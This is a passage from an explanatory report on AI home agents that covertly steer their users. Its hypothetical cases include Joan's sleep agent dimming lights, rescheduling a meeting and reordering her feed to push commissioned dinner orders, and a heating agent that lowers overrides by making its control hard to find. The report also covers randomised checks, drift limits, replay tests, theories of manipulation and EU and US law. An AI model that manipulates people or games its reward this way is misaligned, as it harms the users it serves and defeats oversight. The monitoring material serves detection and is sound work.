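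| Limits on drift and repetition | Some setting up; useful changes blocked | Slow changes and frequent small ones | The agent steers within the limits | Winter, a new baby, a new job |
| Monthly list of changed defaults | About ten minutes a month | Schedules and automations that people have forgotten | Long lists go unread | Changes the person asked for and forgot |
| One-step reversal | The developer has to save old settings | Changes that people disliked but left alone | Some actions can't be reversed | Guests, illness, a cold night |

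#### Random periods on a fixed schedule

A coin flip or random number generator determines which evenings the agent is off and a simple schedule, written in advance, runs instead. These evenings provide the missing control group. Seasons and changed habits don't bias the comparison, because they are as likely to fall on evenings with the agent as on evenings without it. The choice must be random, since switching the agent off every Sunday would compare Sundays with the rest of the week.

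A single household can detect only a very large effect this way because it has so few evenings to compare. A company can detect smaller effects by pooling data from many customers. If each customer has one random evening a week without the agent, the company needs about 600 of those evenings to detect an increase from 20% to 25% in the share of evenings with an order. With 100 customers, that would take six weeks.

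That estimate ignores carry-over from one evening to the next, so it may be better to switch the agent off for whole weeks, as in a trial. The household also needs to pause any automations the agent has written, because they would otherwise keep running.

A company that tests its data every month will get false alarms. If each test uses the usual 5% significance level, an agent that is doing nothing wrong has a 46% chance of failing at least one test in a year. The company should decide in advance how many tests it will run and set a stricter threshold to match.

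#### Limits on drift and repetition

Limits on an agent's changes should be measured from the setting the person chose, not from the most recent setting. Suppose an agent may change the heating by up to 0.5°C at a time. If it lowers the temperature by 0.1°C a week, it never breaks that rule, but after 20 weeks the room is 2°C colder. A rule that the heating must stay within 1°C of the temperature the person chose would stop it after ten weeks.

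Actions that can't be limited by temperature or brightness need a limit on how often the agent takes them. For example, Joan could let her agent postpone groceries twice a month and require it to ask before doing so a third time. Permissions based on device type lack this kind of limit.

Seasonal changes cause most of the problems with these limits. A lighting limit that Joan sets in June will raise alarms in December, when she needs the lights on hours earlier. She could tie the limit to sunset or set a new reference each season. But if she resets her temperature reference to the current temperature every quarter, a 1°C limit allows a drift of 4°C in a year. She should choose each new reference herself instead of approving the agent's latest setting.

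Software outside the agent has to enforce the limit, and the agent must not be able to change that limit. In Home Assistant, this rules out giving the agent full administrator access. A limit still can't catch steering that depends on timing. For example, the agent might dim the kitchen lights to 30% only when Joan is about to cook, even if 30% is always within the limit.

#### A list of changed defaults

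Once a month, the household should get a list of every standing setting that differs from the previous list and from the original set-up. Each line should give the old and new values, who made the change and a link to undo it. The list should include things that have disappeared, such as a deleted reminder or a missing dashboard button, because people are least likely to notice those themselves.

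The evidence from Californian thermostats suggests that schedules can stay unchanged for years, so even one review a year could catch a lot. But the list won't show single actions, such as the 5:45 meeting, or why the agent made a change.

The main practical problem is how much there is to read. Bhutani compares searching through hundreds of device entries in Home Assistant to having a job, and so gave the task to Claude. An AI model could also sort a monthly list and put lasting changes to meals, sleep or spending at the top. This should be a different model from the one running the home, and it should have read-only access. The list should come from the hub's records.

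#### One-step reversal

A single control returns the home to settings the person saved earlier. It should be outside any dashboard the agent built, ideally on a wall. The saved settings also have to stay in place until the person cancels them, so that the agent can't keep restoring its own, as staff in the Delaware residences kept restoring the default.

The number of overrides is more informative when changes are easy to reverse. If undoing a change takes one press, a household that leaves it alone is a little more likely to be content with it. But people may not have noticed the change, or may leave it alone because they share the room. A sudden run of reversals may only mean that visitors are staying or somebody has flu.

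The control can't undo an evening that has already happened. A colleague has attended the meeting, and Joan has eaten the noodles. So the agent needs to ask before it takes actions that involve other people or money, and show the alternatives when it asks.

### Following up an alarm

When a check raises an alarm, a company can replay the agent's decision. It gives a copy of the agent the same calendar and request, and stops the copy from sending real invitations. One replay isn't enough, because an agent doesn't always behave the same way, even with the same input (Díaz, Kern and Olive, *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*).

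The company could rerun the decision 20 times as it happened and 20 times with one fact changed, that Joan has already ordered dinner. Suppose the agent picks 5:45 in 18 of the first 20 runs but only 9 of the second 20. Whether Joan has ordered dinner should not affect when her colleague gets an hour of her time, so the company would need a good explanation for the gap.

The household can run a similar test without the operator's help. It can withdraw the agent's access to the control it suspects in randomly chosen weeks and count dinners, although it will have to run the test for a long time unless the effect is large. If neither test finds an effect, the supermarket's preselected box and Joan's deadline at work are still possible explanations.

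## Which influence is unacceptable and what the law covers

Any arrangement of a room, feed or calendar influences the people who use it. Kitchen lights have to be set at some level, and a meeting has to take place at some hour. An experiment could show that Joan's sleep agent leads her to order more dinners, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent had wronged her or its operator had broken the law.

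Whether Joan's agent counts as manipulative can depend on which philosophical test an evaluator picks. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, has a hypothetical example that is also useful for comparing the tests. One agent nudges a person to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk. Another gives the same nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer that wants its customers to behave in a certain way.

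### Hidden influence

In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as covertly subverting someone's decision-making by exploiting their weaknesses. They consider influence covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

Joan could see most of what her agent did. The kitchen was dim, and the agent told her about the meeting. But she couldn't see the commission, or that the kitchen stayed bright on evenings when she had already ordered. The agent therefore fails the test only if the evaluator applies it to the agent's aim and the pattern of its settings, as well as to each setting. The same applies to the prompts to stand up. Both are equally visible, but the insurer's counts as hidden if the person takes it for a health warning.

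The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that people can manipulate each other openly. When a man sulks until his wife cancels her evening out, she may know exactly what he is doing and still give in. A defender of the hiddenness test can fairly reply that sulking is pressure, which is wrong for a different reason. But an evaluator then needs another test for an agent that openly resets the thermostat to its chosen temperature every morning until the household gives up.

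### Influence that bypasses reason

Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, argued in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. The dim kitchen and the noodle photograph fit this description because neither gave Joan an argument to consider.

The test also applies to the bedroom lights at 10:15, which Joan wanted. Hardly any change to a room appeals to reflection, so the test could count them all as manipulation. Sunstein can reply that manipulation comes in degrees and isn't always wrong. Joan also reflected to some extent when she signed up for a sleep agent, which is probably enough to justify the bedroom lights, but she never had a chance to reflect on an agent that sells dinners.

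The philosopher Robert Noggle offers a narrower version in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). On his account, a manipulator tries to lead someone into a mistake, such as holding a false belief or feeling more fear than the situation deserves. A wordless nudge can then be innocent if it draws attention to something that matters. For example, a buzz that gets a person out of a chair when their circulation is poor would not be manipulation.

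The 5:45 meeting is a hard case for both versions. By seven, Joan really was hungry and had less time to cook, so ordering noodles was a sensible decision. The agent had changed the facts and left her reasoning alone. Noggle could look for an earlier mistake, such as Joan's belief that the agent had picked the time for her convenience. But Joan lets her agent make small changes without asking, so it could have booked the meeting whatever she believed.

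### Carelessness about a person's reasons

Klenk's own account, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), fits the meeting better. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows them a reason to do it. Manipulation in this sense requires neither secrecy nor a mistake. An agent rewarded for orders is careless in this way almost by design, since its reward depends on how many dinners Joan orders and not on why she orders them.

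However, much harmless behaviour is also careless in this sense. A host who puts on cheerful music wants the guests to relax but gives them no reason to. An honest sleep agent dims the bedroom because dim light helps people sleep. Klenk can accept that some manipulation is harmless. An evaluator could then use the test to identify which actions need a justification, but not to decide whether they have one. Joan's own request justifies dimming the bedroom lights.

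On this account, how the agent delivers a prompt matters as much as who benefits. An agent that advises a person to stand up gives them a reason if it shows them the heart-rate reading behind the advice. It is careless if it uses a buzz only because buzzes get people out of chairs, even if the aim is to improve their health.

### Whose interests the influence serves

The workshop's example suggests a simpler test, which is whom the nudge is for. That is the main difference between the two agents, since they give the same nudge. Joan's case looks equally clear, because the operator gets the commission while she gets the bill.

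Used alone, though, this test gives odd results, so a conflict of interest is better as a warning sign than as a definition. If an agent secretly got Joan to cook more because its maker thought takeaway food was bad for her, she might be healthier and still resent it. An openly paid salesperson can serve their own interests without manipulating anybody.

The insurer's and the customer's interests can also coincide. Standing up may suit both, and the customer might even get a lower premium. The revealing cases are those where their interests diverge, such as when the customer has sprained an ankle but is still two stands short of the insurer's daily target.

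| Test | Joan's dinners | Standing up, for health | Standing up, for an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | Yes, because the aim is | No, if the person knows why the agent is prompting them | Yes, unless they know about the insurer |
| Does it fail to engage reflection? | Yes for the lights and feed; unclear for the meeting | Depends on whether the prompt explains itself | Same |
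| Does it lead to a mistake? | Yes, if she relies on the agent's choices being for her benefit | No | Yes, if they take it for a health warning |
| Is the agent careless about reasons? | Yes | No, if it shows the reading | Yes, if it cares only about compliance |
| Does it serve someone else? | Yes | No | Mainly, though the person may benefit too |

An evaluator can judge an agent's influence without first settling the philosophy. Under a workable rule, which is the author's own proposal, influence is unacceptable if the agent would have chosen differently had it pursued only the aims the person knows about, and the person would object on learning of its other aims. A trial that runs the agent with and without its undeclared aim can test the first condition, and interviews afterwards can test the second.

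The rule misses some cases. For example, Joan's heating agent could pursue its declared aim of fewer overrides by making the temperature control hard to find. Klenk's test catches this, because a hard-to-find control gives Joan no reason to prefer 19 °C.

### Whether disclosure solves the problem

If secrecy makes the influence wrong, the obvious remedy is to tell people about it. An operator might fear that a nudge will stop working once people know about it. The philosopher Luc Bovens similarly wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark".

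*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications that compared nudges with and without a disclosure. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (plausible range 0.01 to 0.23), or about five minutes in the earlier bedtime example. Researchers designed these nudges, so the results are not evidence about AI agents.

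That small advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to −0.09 and −0.04, neither clearly different from zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. In studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosed and covert nudges worked about equally well. Bruns and colleagues suspect that some disclosures worked because they also asked people to help the researchers.

The safest reading is that disclosure doesn't weaken these nudges much. But 103 of the 117 effects came from studies of defaults, and nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory. The two effects measured in the field averaged 0.02. People might also react worse to an operator that discloses a commission than to a researcher who discloses a default that favours a charity.

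If disclosed nudges do work as well as hidden ones, an honest operator has no good reason for secrecy. It could tell Joan that it dims her bedroom to make her sleepy, and the dimming would work about as well. But disclosure might then do little to protect people. Joan might read that her agent earns money from dinners and still order just as many noodles. She would have had a fair chance to refuse, which answers the objection that the influence is hidden, but the effect on her diet would be the same.

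What the operator discloses also matters. Bruns and colleagues note that a disclosure can cover a nudge's existence, its intended effect, how it works or who is behind it. Joan learned from "Evening lighting on" that something had changed, but she needed to know what the change was for and who would profit from it.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems and has applied since February 2025. The Act's preamble, as quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, refers to AI that deceives people "by nudging them into decisions" in ways that impair their autonomy.

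The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because violating them carries the Act's highest fines. An authority would have to establish every element below, though any one of the three techniques is enough.

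| Element | The Commission's reading | Joan's sleep agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | Includes both the provider and a business that uses the system | Met, if the operator sells it in the EU |
| Subliminal technique | Influence that escapes awareness, such as images too brief to notice, or misdirection | Doubtful. Joan saw the lights, though not their purpose |
| Purposefully manipulative technique | One that aims to steer people in a way that undermines their free choice, often through biases or circumstances | Probably met. The agent took advantage of a late meeting and an empty fridge |
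| Deceptive technique | False or misleading information | Arguable. The messages were true but left out the commission |
| Material distortion of behaviour | A substantially reduced ability to make an informed decision, leading to a different decision | Arguable. She lacked relevant information, but the effect may be small |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Serious damage to health, property or finances | Almost certainly not met |

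The guidelines' closest example to influence without words is *sensory manipulation*, in which an AI system uses background sound or images to change people's moods. A lighting agent could do much the same. The Commission also includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training, even if nobody planned it, which could cover a heating agent that learned to make its own controls hard to find. It exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

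According to the European Commission's guidelines, an informed decision can require knowing how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Joan clearly didn't know that. An authority would normally consider how the technique affects an average member of the targeted group, but it can consider a particular individual where the manipulation is highly personalised. The authority needs a plausible causal link between the technique and the distortion of behaviour, and it only has to show that the distortion is likely. A randomised trial would be useful here, because information about a system's real-life effects counts as evidence under the guidelines.

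#### Why the noodles fall short

Suppose the agent raises the share of evenings on which Joan orders dinner from 20% to 25%. That is about 18 extra dinners a year. If each costs €10 more than cooking, she loses roughly €180, which few people would call significant harm.

Across 100,000 customers, the loss is €18 million. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, an operator can take a small amount from each of many people without breaking the ban.

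The answer could change with a different aim or customer. An agent that steered a recovering gambler towards betting could easily cause serious financial harm. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that takes advantage of people's age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. The Commission says those circumstances may include temporary ones such as heavy debt, but not loneliness. This ban requires significant harm, but not a reduced ability to make an informed decision.

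The guidelines are lenient about well-meant influence. They list a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm. An insurer's agent that makes people stand up would probably fall outside the ban too, since standing up rarely causes harm. If it sent their vital signs to the insurer, data protection law would be a bigger obstacle, because companies need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process health data.

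National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. A company that violates them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Notices and logs

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, extending Article 5 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These additions don't concern how a home agent controls lights or a calendar.

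Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Joan already knows this because she signed up for an AI agent, and she wouldn't learn about the commission from this disclosure.

The Act also requires providers of *high-risk* systems to build in automatic record-keeping. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for many systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even then, the rules probably won't cover a comfort agent. An AI system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a product, but the European Parliament and Council specify that a system meant only for convenience or user assistance has no safety function.

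### Consumer and platform law in the EU

Consumer law fits Joan's case much better than the AI Act. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans business practices that mislead consumers or pressure them into decisions. The European Commission points out that the directive applies even when the harm isn't significant. Under Article 7, concealing the commercial intent of a practice is misleading if doing so is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made.

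The operator's instructions would be the best evidence, much more useful than a month of lighting logs. An authority that obtained them could show that the agent had a commercial aim and that the company had concealed it. The authority would still have to argue that the concealment was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, but it wouldn't have to prove that the concealment caused any particular noodle order.

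Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. The article's examples include giving one choice more prominence and making a service harder to leave than to join. An authority would have to show that the design has this effect, but not that it causes significant harm.

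Article 25 covers fewer home agents than its wording suggests. An *online platform* is a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. Joan's sleep agent isn't an online platform, so Article 25 wouldn't apply if the agent built her a dashboard with "Order dinner" on the first screen and her recipes three menus down. The same layout on a large delivery marketplace might violate it. The article also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. For feeds, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what they recommend, but this duty doesn't apply to an outside agent that reorders the feed afterwards.

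Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive covers defaults in online shops. Consumers can reclaim an extra payment if the trader inferred their consent from a preselected option. The rule is written for a person who failed to untick the box. It is less clear how it applies when a supermarket preselects ready meals and an agent accepts them on Joan's behalf.

#### The code of practice and the Digital Fairness Act

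Companies that build AI models can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

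The code addresses large-scale manipulation, meaning models that could help to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The model's developer has to show the EU's AI Office that it has measured this risk and kept it acceptable. The operator of Joan's agent only rents a model, so it has no duties under this chapter. A developer could comply fully without testing how its model controls household devices such as a kitchen light.

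The Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of the gaps. The Commission has said it should address manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, which may help with feeds and dashboards. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so the Act imposes no duties in December 2026.

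### The United States

The US has no federal law specifically against manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on an old ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, it must prove that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decision. Failing to disclose a commission on Joan's dinners could plausibly count as deception.

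To show unfairness, the FTC must prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. So US law might cover the €18 million example, which the EU's ban on manipulative AI probably wouldn't. The operator could argue that Joan was free to make an omelette, but the FTC could answer that she couldn't reasonably avoid an influence she had no reason to suspect.

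The FTC's case against Amazon shows that making a service hard to cancel can cost a company money. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime without proper consent and of making it hard to cancel. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long war epic. According to the complaint, it involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them the terms. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

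The case rested largely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel recurring charges. An agent that enrolled Joan in a weekly meal plan and hid the cancel button could break this law. Dimming her kitchen so that she bought a single bowl of noodles would not break it, because the purchase isn't a recurring charge. Because Amazon settled, no court decided how difficult cancelling can be before it breaks the law.

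#### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, comes much closer to covering Joan's problem. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

Warner had released a draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in June. It would let people appoint an agent to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. In return, the agent may not manage a person's purchases, content or account settings in a way that benefits the agent at the person's expense, causes foreseeable harm, or is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". Any one of these is a violation, so the FTC could act because Joan reasonably expected a sleep agent to leave her dinners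 alone, without proving that she suffered harm.

The draft would also bar the agent from using her data for advertising or behavioural profiling, and require it to keep a real-time record of its actions that she could ask to see. The operator couldn't escape these duties by mentioning the commission in its terms of service, because no form of consent can waive them. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

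The main gap is in the home. The duties cover what an agent does with a person's online interactions, purchases, accounts and content. A calendar on a large platform probably qualifies, but a lamp controlled through a computer in Joan's hallway probably doesn't. The draft forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", but the commission in Joan's case goes to the company that runs the agent. A court might treat the agent and the company as the same, but clearer wording would help. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a person's browser and appear to the platform as that person. The firm also expects sellers to try to influence agents instead of shoppers, and the experiments with preselected groceries suggest this would work.

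### What each rule reaches

| Rule | Home devices | Feeds and apps | Calendars | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Any setting, if serious harm is likely | Same | Same | A national authority: the technique, the distortion, likely significant harm and a plausible link |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Settings that serve a concealed sale | Same | Same | An authority or claimant: a misleading or aggressive practice likely to change an average consumer's decision |
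| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | None | A platform's own screens | None, in most cases | A national regulator or the Commission: a design that deceives, manipulates or impairs free choice |
| Code of practice | Only large-scale risks from the underlying model | Same | Same | The model's developer: that it has assessed the risk and kept it acceptable |
| FTC rules on unfair and deceptive practices | Settings that serve a concealed sale or cause unavoidable injury | Same, plus subscriptions that are hard to cancel | Same as for devices | The FTC: a misleading omission, or substantial injury |
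| AI AGENT Act (not law) | Doubtful | Agents acting on large platforms | Probably, on large platforms | The FTC: a breach of one of the agent's duties |

Some influence isn't covered by any row of the table. Suppose a man tells the family's agent to cool the living room at ten so that his wife goes to bed earlier. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and consumer law doesn't apply because he isn't selling her anything. Laws on domestic abuse might apply if the behaviour were part of a pattern of control, but doing this occasionally would break no rule described here.

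An honest company could also escape the law. Suppose Joan's heating agent has gradually got her used to 19 °C, as a side effect of a reward that nobody thought through. She has bought nothing because of it, her energy bill is lower and her health is fine. No authority would have a strong case against the company, although Joan never agreed to the change and might have refused if asked.
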